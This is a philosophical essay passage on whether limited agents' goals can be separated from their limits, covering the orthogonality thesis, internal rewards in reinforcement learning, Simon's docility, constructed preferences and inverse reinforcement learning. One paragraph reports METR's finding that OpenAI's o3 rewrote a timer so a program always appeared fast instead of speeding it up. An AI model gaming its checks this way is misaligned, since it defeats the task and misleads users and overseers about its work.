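Most goals that anyone would think of do fit. A goal such as "as many yeses as possible" takes only a few instructions, whatever n is. An agent can also hold a complex goal indirectly, for example by wanting whatever is written in a particular envelope, but it must then be able to get the envelope and read it.

A designer can still score the machine's behaviour by a goal that is too large for the machine to store, and at least one program will score highest. That program may follow a crude rule that happens to suit the goal fairly well, so the machine could run the best program for the goal without being guided by the goal. The substitution test therefore supports neutral assessment, since it shows that any goal can be used to assess a limited machine. It gives little support to free combination, because it does not show that every goal could guide such a machine.

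### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known defence of the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. In his examples, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate digits of π.

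Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. To count as having a goal, an agent may also need to connect the goal with its decisions, which requires processing power. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints weak, which is reasonable for the highly intelligent machines he had in mind, but they matter more for an agent with eight megabytes of memory.

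Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, agrees that a goal can be too complex for a given agent. He therefore claims only that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal. The same is not true of less intelligent agents. An agent with the brain of a wasp, for example, presumably cannot want a country to have a fair constitution. The claim that any goal can be combined with any level of competence is therefore false at low levels.

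Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes an exception for goals that are intractable to pursue. Its examples include making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and making a certain hash (a scrambled summary) of the state of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could achieve either goal, even for an enormous reward.

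Yudkowsky tests other goals by asking what a person could do if aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty, and they would still remember to eat and plan ahead. According to the weak form of the thesis, some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively without being paid, because it wants them for their own sake. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be any less efficient or more complicated than the task requires. The article excludes goals that specify how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. A particular design may also suit only some goals, since the thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design.

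In the comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that nobody knows enough to be 99% confident in the thesis. His doubts were about efficiency. If a system uses only a billionth of its storage to represent its goal, small parts of the system cannot contain much information about that goal. An agent with a complex goal would then have to do at least slightly more work than one with a simple goal. Christiano also suggested that a large system might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from spreading for their own sake, and that a system whose only goal was to expand could save some of that effort.

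Yudkowsky would have counted the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be about 95% as efficient as any other agent with the same resources, whereas Christiano had in mind an efficiency gap that shrinks towards zero. So they disagreed partly about how strong the thesis is. Christiano said he would call the thesis at least "very likely" if half the efficiency were enough.

All these claims concern which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against confusing them with claims about which agents people are likely to build. Some goals could be much harder to build into a machine than others, even if a suitable machine could exist for every goal.

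### When the agent has to work out what it wants

The substitution test assumes that a goal is complete before it goes into the formula. Limited agents often have goals that are much less complete than a utility function. Tenenbaum's would-be marathon runner has chosen neither a race nor a finishing time, and she couldn't have decided in advance how her goal applies to every injury or family emergency. An ideal agent would already have a ranking covering these cases. The runner has to work out what her goal amounts to as they arise, and she can do this well or badly. If working out a goal is part of reasoning, a theory that assesses only her choice of means leaves out much of what makes a limited agent rational.

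Specificationism is the view that people reason about ends by making them more specific. Henry Richardson defended it in a 1994 book, and Elijah Millgram describes it as the view that some practical reasoning "consists in filling in overly abstract ends". Steve Petersen quotes this description in an argument against Bostrom in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He points out that even "maximize paperclips" doesn't determine whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine whose goal is to make as many as possible is much less dangerous.

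No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen infers that a machine would have to learn its final goal. This raises what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal already. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn better final goals. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, most readers think he has changed what he cares about and is better for it. One could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but happiness is too vague a goal to settle how anyone should live. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between finding a means to a vague end and working out what the end is.

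Petersen's answer to the dilemma is coherence. An agent can look for the version of each goal that best fits its other goals and its beliefs, without treating any of them as beyond revision. For example, if its goals both require and forbid paperclips under 20 nanometres long, it must resolve the conflict. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. If he is right, an agent can assess its final goals by a rational standard without having a further goal.

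Petersen then argues that coherence could make a highly intelligent machine ethical. An agent's plans have to fit with those of its future selves. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between future selves and descendants, or between past selves and designers. A machine still working out its goal would therefore take account of what its designers wanted, and then of what other people want, since the designers' goals are also continuous with other people's. Petersen thinks that seeking coherence among everyone's goals plausibly just is ethical reasoning. He put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

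### How an instrumentalist can reply

Instrumentalists hold that reason serves ends but doesn't supply them. They can still accept, as Simon did, that people think hard about what they want. He wrote that people can argue about values when pursuing one value affects others, when a value is acquired, or when it serves a more final one. One can sensibly advise a student to borrow to finish a degree, even though living within one's income may look like an ultimate principle. People also discover their tastes while comparing options, as when they visit car dealers. In such cases they are reasoning about means, or about facts about themselves.

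The same reply applies to a method of learning goals that Petersen discusses. Daniel Dewey proposed that a machine could give each possible utility function a probability of being the right one, then average over them. Suppose it gives 60% to a function that counts only usable paperclips and 40% to one that counts all paperclips. It can make either 100 usable clips or 200 that are too small to use. The 100 usable clips are worth 100 on either function, while the 200 small ones are worth an average of 0.4 × 200 = 80, so the machine makes the usable clips. Petersen regards this as coherence reasoning, because the machine's beliefs and goals shape each other. But the machine is also applying the expected-utility rule, with uncertainty about which utility function is right, and someone has to supply the criterion for setting the 60% and 40%. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) still lists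 the apparent need for a further standard among the approach's unsolved problems.

Another reply is that people do reason about final ends, but coherence does not favour any particular ends. A man who wants to ruin a rival also has a vague goal. He has to decide whether poverty or disgrace would count as ruin, and how much of his own life to devote to it. He can specify his goal as carefully as the marathon runner specifies hers, and end up with a clearer plan for ruining the rival. Petersen reports an objection of this kind by Allan Gibbard, who thought that an entirely coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering.

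The most famous example of a supposedly irrational goal supports this reply. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day, and Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom answered that the man could still be excellent at choosing means to his ends. In a discussion Petersen describes, Sharon Street imagined such a person, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

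Hortense is clearly in trouble because her preferences on other days conflict with her preferences on Tuesdays. Street also described a person who feels pain on Tuesdays but is calmly indifferent to it when it comes. This person can be indifferent to future Tuesdays without any conflict, as Petersen agrees. Hortense is therefore irrational because her preferences conflict, and neutral assessment has always allowed people to criticise such conflicts.

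Petersen's step from coherence to ethics is also doubtful. A daughter can know that her parents raised her to be a doctor and see that she is in many ways a continuation of them, without concluding that she ought to become a doctor. Their intentions determine what she should do only if she wants to do what they intended. Similarly, a machine could understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and still have no reason to prefer useful ones, unless its unfinished goal was already to make what they had in mind.

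Limited computing power also doesn't by itself make an agent's ends vague. A chess program and a mail sorter both have exact goals. Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in full, such as making as many objects as possible of a given alloy, shape and size. If such a goal could drive a superintelligent machine, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". The argument from vague ends is strongest for agents like people, who have complicated goals and meet situations nobody foresaw.

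### What would settle the dispute

Specificationists have a good case that limited agents must often reason about what their ends consist in. To overturn neutral assessment, they would also have to show that this reasoning rules out some end because of its content, whatever else the agent wants and believes. They might argue that anyone who wants suffering for its own sake will have plans that defeat one another, however carefully the details are worked out. A single coherent agent with that end would refute the argument. Gibbard's Caligula seems to be one, although a one-sentence description of him cannot show that all his plans would fit together.

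*General purpose intelligence* sets out what someone must believe to deny the orthogonality thesis, which holds that competent agents can have any goal. They must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also believe that a being with that goal would fail to design such an algorithm, even with as much time, intelligence and other resources as it liked. According to Arbital, existing formulas for agents with enormous computing power work for any utility function. An opponent would have to explain why researchers could make these formulas practical for an agent that protects all sentient life but not for one that makes paperclips.

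To show that the revised standards rule out a goal, an opponent needs a proof that an agent that wants the goal for its own sake must do worse than an agent hired to pursue it on the same machine. Showing that the goal is NP-hard to achieve would not be enough, because that difficulty would hinder both agents equally. Pointing to the storage that complex goals require isn't enough either, since the hired agent also has to store a description of what its employer wants.

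## Whether an agent's limits shape its goals

Designers usually reward a machine for exactly what they want it to achieve. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that a machine with limited computing power should often have a different goal from its designer, and that the best goal for it depends on its limits. So limits may affect which goals agents have, or which ones designers should give them, even if neutral assessment is right and the standard of rationality rejects no goal.

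### Rewarding a machine for something else

Sorg and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. They separated the designer's goal from the internal reward, which is the quantity the program tries to maximize. The designer looks for the best internal reward R*:

R* = argmax E[designer's score when the agent maximizes R], over all available rewards R

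The designer's own goal is one of the available rewards, so R* can never do worse than that goal. The researchers conjectured that R* does strictly better for many limited agents, but that an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward, because it already does as well as possible when it pursues the designer's goal.

Suppose a robot stands at the left end of a corridor and must reach a charger five squares to its right. It can plan only two moves ahead, and its only reward is for reaching the charger. At the start, no pair of moves brings a reward, so it moves left or right at random, staying put when it hits the wall, until the charger is two squares away. On average, it reaches the charger in 14 moves. If the designer adds a small reward for entering a square for the first time, the robot heads straight down the corridor and arrives in five. A robot that could plan five moves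 ahead would do the same without the extra reward.

Most of the experiments used a simulated bird. In the first, it lived on a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm from anywhere but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in the same place. Repeating an action earned 0.5 after two steps and 0.98 after 50.

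Getting a worm required planning at most eight steps ahead, so birds that could plan that far gained nothing from the extra reward. Birds that couldn't plan at all also gained nothing, since they moved at random whatever the reward. The extra reward greatly helped birds between these extremes, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead would have.

In three other experiments, the bird could plan without limit but had a poor model of its world. In one, it could see the worm only when they were in the same square, and it did not remember which corridors it had checked. In another, it passed through a dark room where it could not tell two squares apart. In the third, a fan usually blew it away from the worm, but in its model, its movements did not depend on where the worm was. The table shows how many worms it ate per 10,000 steps.

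| Problem | Moving at random | Rewarded only for worms | Best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the hidden-worm problem, the comparison agent kept track of where it had already looked. In the other two problems, the comparison agent was the best of those that took the longer route.

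When the worm was hidden, the bird rewarded only for worms ate fewer than two in 200,000 steps. After its first meal it probably kept returning to the same corridor, although the next worm always appeared in a different one. The best reward gave almost seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. In the dark room, the bird rewarded only for worms went in and out on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other. In both the dark room and the setting with the fan, the best reward included a small bonus for rarely tried actions and a large penalty for going where the bird's predictions had been wrong, which led the bird to avoid those places.

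The last experiment used a standard test problem in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped the learning program at every level of detail except the coarsest.

These experiments show that a different reward can make up for a flawed design, but not that the best design needs one. Sorg and colleagues could not find the best program that pursued only the designer's goal, so they compared their results with conventional programs. A programmer might have achieved much the same by leaving the reward alone and adding a rule that made the bird vary its route. Finding the right reward also took a lot of computation, because the researchers had to simulate agents with many candidate rewards. According to *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), such exhaustive searches don't scale to larger problems. In *Reward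 Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh proposed adjusting the reward while the agent learns.

### Never being satisfied

People soon get used to a higher standard of living, and they compare what they have with what they might have had. Both habits make it hard to stay happy. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to explore whether these habits might also be useful. They adjusted each agent's ordinary task reward according to how it compared with the agent's expectations and with an aspiration level. These agents were less happy by the study's measure, but they learned faster and did better at the task in a wide range of environments.

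The comparisons helped by encouraging exploration. Suppose most places contain nothing, and an agent initially values every place at zero. If its aspiration level is 1, each visit to an empty place counts as −1, so the agent values empty places it has visited less than unexplored ones and moves on. Without the aspiration level, it would value both equally.

Advanced Science News' *Always wanting more makes humans better learners* reports that constant comparison and many similar options led to dissatisfaction and worse performance. The simulations make it plausible that wanting more than one has helps a learner with little experience, but they do not show that human restlessness evolved for this reason.

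### Accepting guidance one cannot check

Simon argued that human limits could explain why people help strangers to their own disadvantage. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), he used "altruism" in the geneticists' sense, for behaviour that lowers the altruist's expected number of children and raises other people's. Giving away money is altruism in this sense only if the giver can expect to have fewer children as a result.

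Suppose a fraction p of the population are altruists, and everyone would have X children on average if nobody were altruistic. Each altruist gives up c children and helps others enough to add b children, spread at random across the population. The average numbers of children are then:

altruists: X − c + bp

others: X + bp

Altruists always have fewer children, so if altruism is inherited, it should become rarer with each generation.

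Simon then added docility, by which he meant a readiness to learn from other people. Nobody can check most of what they learn. People avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without having reviewed the medical evidence. These lessons are useful on the whole, so docile people have d more children on average. But they also learn to make sacrifices for others, because they often cannot tell which lessons benefit them and which benefit only society. The averages become:

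docile altruists: X + d − c + bp

others: X + bp

The altruists now have more children whenever d > c. For example, if X = 2, d = 0.5, c = 0.2, b = 1 and p = 0.6, the altruists have 2.9 children on average and the others have 2.6. If society demanded so much that c rose to 0.6, the altruists would average 0.1 fewer children than the others, whatever b was.

Simon called altruism a "tax" on the benefits of docility. Limited agents cannot easily avoid it, because the effort of checking every lesson would remove much of docility's value. Guilt and shame also lead people to follow norms they know are bad for them. Society can use docility to teach other goals too. Simon suggested that it could instil a desire for wealth, power or glory if that desire was useful to society and only slightly reduced the number of children individuals had. On his account, people's limits make them open to goals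 they did not choose, and their society determines much of what those goals are.

The main objection is that natural selection should favour people who learn everything useful and reject only the altruistic norms. Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism*, replied that altruistic norms have no common feature that would let a gene block only them. For instance, people commonly learn that immoral acts lead to disease, just as they learn that poor hygiene does. If a gene did make people immune to one altruistic norm, that norm would disappear and others would replace it.

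This reply is convincing for norms whose disadvantages to the individual are hard to see, but people can often recognise a large sacrifice. Gintis allowed for this by letting the people in his model copy those who were doing better. Strong enough copying can eliminate an altruistic norm, though he expected copying to be fairly weak in practice. He also simulated 256 groups, each with its own norm that disadvantaged individuals and either helped or harmed the group. The share of people following such norms rose from 10% to more than 85%, and no group with a norm that harmed the group survived. The result relies partly on successful groups growing faster than others. *Simon's Selection Theory* examines another critical assumption, that social organizations know better than individuals. If a society's teaching is mostly bad, d will be small or negative and docility will not benefit the individual.

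Gintis also considered why people would adopt a norm as their own instead of following it only when it benefits them. He pointed out that people pursue goals that evolved because they used to lead to more descendants, rather than trying to maximize their number of descendants directly. When the environment changes quickly, those goals become outdated, and it helps to have what he called "socially programmable objective functions", which a culture can update faster than genetic evolution can. Someone who has made honesty a goal tells the truth even when a lie would benefit them, because they value honesty for its own sake. If this is right, human limits have affected people's final goals as well as their choice of means.

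### Choosing before knowing what one wants

James March, who wrote with Simon on organizations, doubted that people have settled goals when they choose. *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (March, 1978) described rational choice as two guesses, one about the consequences of an action and one about the chooser's future preferences. Theories of bounded rationality had dealt with the first guess. A student choosing between medicine and music must guess how well she would do at each and what she will care about at forty, which may depend on which one she studies.

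March's *The Technology of Foolishness* lists three "articles of faith" in modern society, the first of which is that purposes exist before choices. March thought people should sometimes act playfully, without a clear purpose, to discover what they might come to want. He did not regard vague and changing preferences as simply a defect to correct.

Simon applied a similar idea to social planning in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), calling it designing without final goals. He compared planning to painting in oils, where each patch of colour can suggest something the painter had not intended, so the goals change as the picture develops. Planners cannot foresee everything their projects will lead to or what later generations will want, so Simon treated their supposedly final goals as criteria for choosing the starting point they leave to their successors. He recommended leaving those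 successors as many options as possible.

Suppose a council owns a plot of land, and future residents are equally likely to want housing or a park there. Whichever the council builds will be worth 10 units if the residents want it and nothing if they don't, so building now is worth 5 on average. Leaving the plot open until the residents can decide reduces the value by 2 units, so waiting is worth 8. An expected-utility maximizer who wanted future residents to get what they want would also wait. The council does not need to know how the land should finally be used, but it still needs a criterion for preferring one starting point to another. Design without final goals thus replaces a detailed goal with a more general one.

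### Prices from arbitrary numbers

People can also be unsure of their present preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball.

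In a second experiment, 132 people heard a sample of an unpleasant noise, so they knew what they were pricing. The researchers asked some of them about hearing it again for 10 cents and others about hearing it again for 50 cents. The participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. Those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. Ariely and colleagues suggested that people start with a range of acceptable prices. An arbitrary number can affect their first answer within that range, and they then make later answers consistent with the first. Their choices can therefore look as if they came from stable preferences when they did not.

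Later researchers found much weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on the prices people put on ordinary goods and none on those they put on lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List published a replication of the noise experiment that found an effect small enough to be due to chance. The large differences in the original experiments are therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary people's valuations usually are.

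Even the original results mainly concern the rate at which people trade money for other things. They do not suggest that an arbitrary number made anyone want more noise. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, went further and found that people sometimes have no settled view of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues pointed out in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (2018) that forming a preference at the moment of choice is not irrational if it is done in a reasonable way. For example, a shopper who has never bought a cordless keyboard can sensibly treat a shop's suggested price as a clue to the keyboard's quality, but not their own social security number.

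### Whose goal stays the same

A defender of the classical view can accept nearly all of this. The designer always wants the bird to eat worms, and rewards novelty only because that leads this bird to eat more of them. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to evolution by looking for the reward functions that lead to evolutionary success. Reproductive success then corresponds to the designer's goal, and curiosity and altruism correspond to the bird's internal reward. The work on docility and arbitrary prices describes what causes people's preferences, and the expected-utility rule was never meant to explain that.

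This reply defends neutral assessment, since having a cause does not make a goal irrational. The experiments are also weak evidence against free combination, because the birds rewarded only for worms were limited agents that still pursued the designer's goal, though badly.

The reply is weaker as an account of what an agent itself wants. Evolution has no purposes, so reproductive success is not the real goal behind all of a person's other goals. A mother who loves her adopted child wants the child to do well for its own sake. She is not making a mistake about how to have more descendants, even if natural selection explains why people are capable of such love.

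Separate specification, the claim that one can state an agent's goals without mentioning how it computes, is harder to defend. In the dark room, the bird's penalty depended on errors in its own model of the world, so one cannot state its reward without referring to how it makes predictions. If that reward is the bird's final goal, separate specification is false here. A defender has to say that the reward is part of the bird's machinery and that the only real goal is the designer's. But Sorg and colleagues explicitly described internal rewards as the agent's goals.

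A reward that designers intend as a means to an end can also lead an agent away from what they want. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had been asked to speed up a program and had instead rewritten the timer so that it always showed a fast result. When METR asked the model whether its users intended such behaviour, it answered no.

### Taking the limits away

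One could test the claim about design by comparing the best program that pursues the designer's goal with the best program that pursues any other goal on the same machine. The result depends on which programs the designer can choose from. If the designer can choose any program the machine can run, as in bounded optimality, changing the reward cannot improve on the best program, because the designer could install that program directly. Changing the reward can help only when the designer is limited to certain programs, such as those that plan a few steps ahead to maximize their reward. Designers often are limited in this way, but changing the reward then looks like one of several ways to improve a program.

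One can test whether a goal is only a means for the agent by removing the limit that made it useful. Without a limit on her time, Schmidtz's house-hunter would drop her aspiration level. The bird, however, would still seek novelty if someone extended its planning to eight steps without changing its reward, even where this meant eating fewer worms. The bird treats novelty as an end, though it is a means for the designer, who would now change the reward.

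The corresponding question about people is whether someone who could check everything society had taught her would give up the altruistic lessons. If she dropped them as soon as she saw that following them was against her own interests, she had followed them only because she misjudged those interests. If she saw this and still wanted to help strangers, her limits would have given her a final goal that could remain once the limits were gone.

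## Whether goals can be told apart from limits in behaviour

An onlooker who sees a woman give money to strangers cannot tell whether she wants to help them or has misjudged her own interests. This makes it hard to specify her goals separately from her limits, because the onlooker apparently can't say what she wants without first deciding how well she reasons.

This difficulty does not arise with perfect maximizers. If a traveller who never errs is indifferent between a bus and a 50-50 gamble between a taxi and a walk, the bus lies exactly halfway between the other two on her utility scale. Enough choices of this kind fix her whole utility function, apart from its zero point and unit. But the onlooker must also know what she believes, which her behaviour may not reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that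 knows exactly how its treatments affect ordinary patients. Two models of the role of blood pressure fit everything it has done, but they favour opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed.

A traveller's goal is harder to infer from her behaviour if she can make mistakes, even when her beliefs are known. She may board the train to Plymouth because she wants to go there, or because she wants to go to Edinburgh and has boarded the wrong train.

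### Every goal fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. They assumed that the observer already knows the policy π, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. A pair of planner and reward fits the agent if p(R) = π. The argument then has four steps:

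1. Every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, and this planner together with R fits the agent.
2. Some absurd pairs always fit. One is a perfect pursuer whose reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. Another is a perfect avoider of the opposite reward, which always takes the action that scores lowest. A third is a planner that ignores its input, paired with a reward of zero for everything.
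3. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any fitting pair yields π by one short instruction, "apply p to R", so no pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair follows from π by a short instruction too.
4. Every fitting pair has a reversed twin. Define the planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

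Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, therefore cannot distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. An assistant that knew only the person's behaviour could do great harm, because whatever it did, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible pair, the one most people would recognise as a person's goals and failings, is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how far an arbitrary number shifts the price someone will pay for wine, and why the shift is larger for chocolate. This is the weakest part of their case. The shortest way to specify what a person does may be to specify the person's real goal and real planner and apply the planner to the goal. The sensible pair would then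 be about as simple as the rest, but simplicity would not single it out, since the reversed twin would still differ from it by only two minus signs.

Another objection is that one could also add cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics, and physicists use Occam's razor without trouble. But an engineer who only needs predictions can use either of two versions of a physical theory that make the same ones, while someone who wants to help the traveller has to know whether to put her on the train to Edinburgh. The online post *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes attributing goals to people to predict them from attributing goals to them to satisfy their preferences.

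### A habit rewritten as a preference

Less absurd pairs can be just as hard to separate. In Ortega and Braun's formula, the probability of an action is proportional to its default probability times e^(βU). Suppose Anna, left to habit, takes tea on one morning in five and coffee on the other four. Tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0. With β = 1, she takes tea with probability

0.2 × e / (0.2 × e + 0.8) ≈ 40%

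Beth has no habit, so her default gives tea and coffee equal probability. Tea is worth 1 + ln 0.2 to her, or about −0.61, and coffee is worth ln 0.8, or about −0.22. Because e^(ln 0.2) is 0.2 and e^(ln 0.8) is 0.8, the formula gives the two drinks the same relative weights as it did for Anna, and Beth also takes tea 40% of the time. An observer who assumed that neither woman had a habit would conclude that both preferred coffee. The observer would be right about Beth but wrong about Anna, and a friend who acted on that conclusion by bringing Anna coffee every morning would be bringing her the drink she liked less.

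The same rewriting works for any habit if one adds (1/β) × ln p₀(a) to the utility of each action and makes the default uniform. A close fit between the formula and someone's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the inferred utilities are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any policy giving every action a nonzero probability has a reward function that fits it, but that function need not be the agent's own.

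Some experiments would separate the two women and others would not.

| Situation | Anna takes tea | Beth takes tea |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning | 40% | 40% |
| A biscuit worth 1 unit comes with the tea | 65% | 65% |
| The pots change places, and Anna's habit is to reach for a particular pot | 92% | 40% |
| More time to think, so that β rises to 10 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The biscuit reveals nothing because it adds the same amount to both women's utility for tea. Swapping the pots works only if Anna's habit concerns the pot. If she habitually thinks of coffee, she will look for it wherever it stands and still take tea 40% of the time. Giving the women more time works only if thinking longer raises β and changes nothing else. An observer who did not know this could suppose that Anna really preferred coffee and that long deliberation confused her.

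### Inferring goals by assuming a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume the agent chooses the best action, apart from random errors. Others assume a particular kind of limited planner and infer the goal and the limits together.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for temptation. Their agents divide the value of a reward by a number that grows with the delay. If the number is one plus the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. When both rewards are thirty days further off, it prefers to wait the extra day for $110. Such an agent may set out for a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way. An agent that foresees the temptation may take a longer route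 to avoid the shop.

In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. A method that ignored temptation inferred that it preferred doughnuts. A new method that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that it preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, though with so few judges that is hard to distinguish from an even split. The agent was also invented, so there was no independent record of what it wanted, and agreement with the judges shows only that people make assumptions about temptation similar to the method's. For agents with non-exponential discounting, such as this one, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the reward generally cannot be inferred from behaviour precisely enough to identify the right optimal policy.

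*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring the goals of agents that plan only a little way ahead. The modelled agent examines a limited number of possible positions, heads for a promising one and then plans again. In a maze with three gems behind locked doors, it may use its first key to get closer to the blue gem and then find that it can no longer reach the gem. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Across ten routes, the method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed agents behave optimally except for random errors.

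The researchers also knew which goal each agent had, so they could check the answers. After three-quarters of a route, the method ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, and 79% of the time when real people had walked the route. In a second task, agents stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The method was right 87% of the time when it assumed the agents' actual way of estimating their distance from the goal, but 43% of the time when the agents used a cruder one. The researchers attributed this partly to the randomness of the cruder agents' behaviour. In both tasks the method chose from a short list of goals, none of which was to avoid a gem or a word, so it could never select the reversed twin.

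Later work loosened some of these assumptions. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers how much computation each of several agents does, but assumes that they share a goal, such as winning at chess. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robotics study, replaces the list of goals with open-ended programs, but still assumes a boundedly rational planner.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play games about shared resources with a scripted partner. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They estimated these weights jointly with the model's short-sightedness, random lapses and tendency to repeat its last move. Without instructions about what to value,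 the models gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games, although in separate one-off choices they had seemed to weight it about as much as their own. When instructed to care only about the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another.

Estimates from one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the model pursued its instructions perfectly, so they capture something stable. But the tendency to repeat a move appears beside utility in the formula, as Anna's habit does. A preference for consistency would have exactly the same effect in the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan. Abels and colleagues assumed that repetition was a limit, and acknowledged that their method "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making".

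Skalse and Abate concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild errors about the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), had shown how far an agent can depart from the standard models before the inference fails. The usual assumption that the agent errs at random leads to the right policy only if the agent takes the best action more often than any other. Anna does not meet this condition because she takes the worse drink on most mornings.

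Computational rationality could supply a planner, since it assumes that people make the best use of limited minds. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that the approach assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### What other evidence adds

Knowing how an agent makes decisions can reveal its goal when its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that he may hold the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. If she wants his money, the program that makes her decisions estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high. If she wants to flatter him by losing, the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Anyone who could read the program would know which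 goal Alice had, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represented that.

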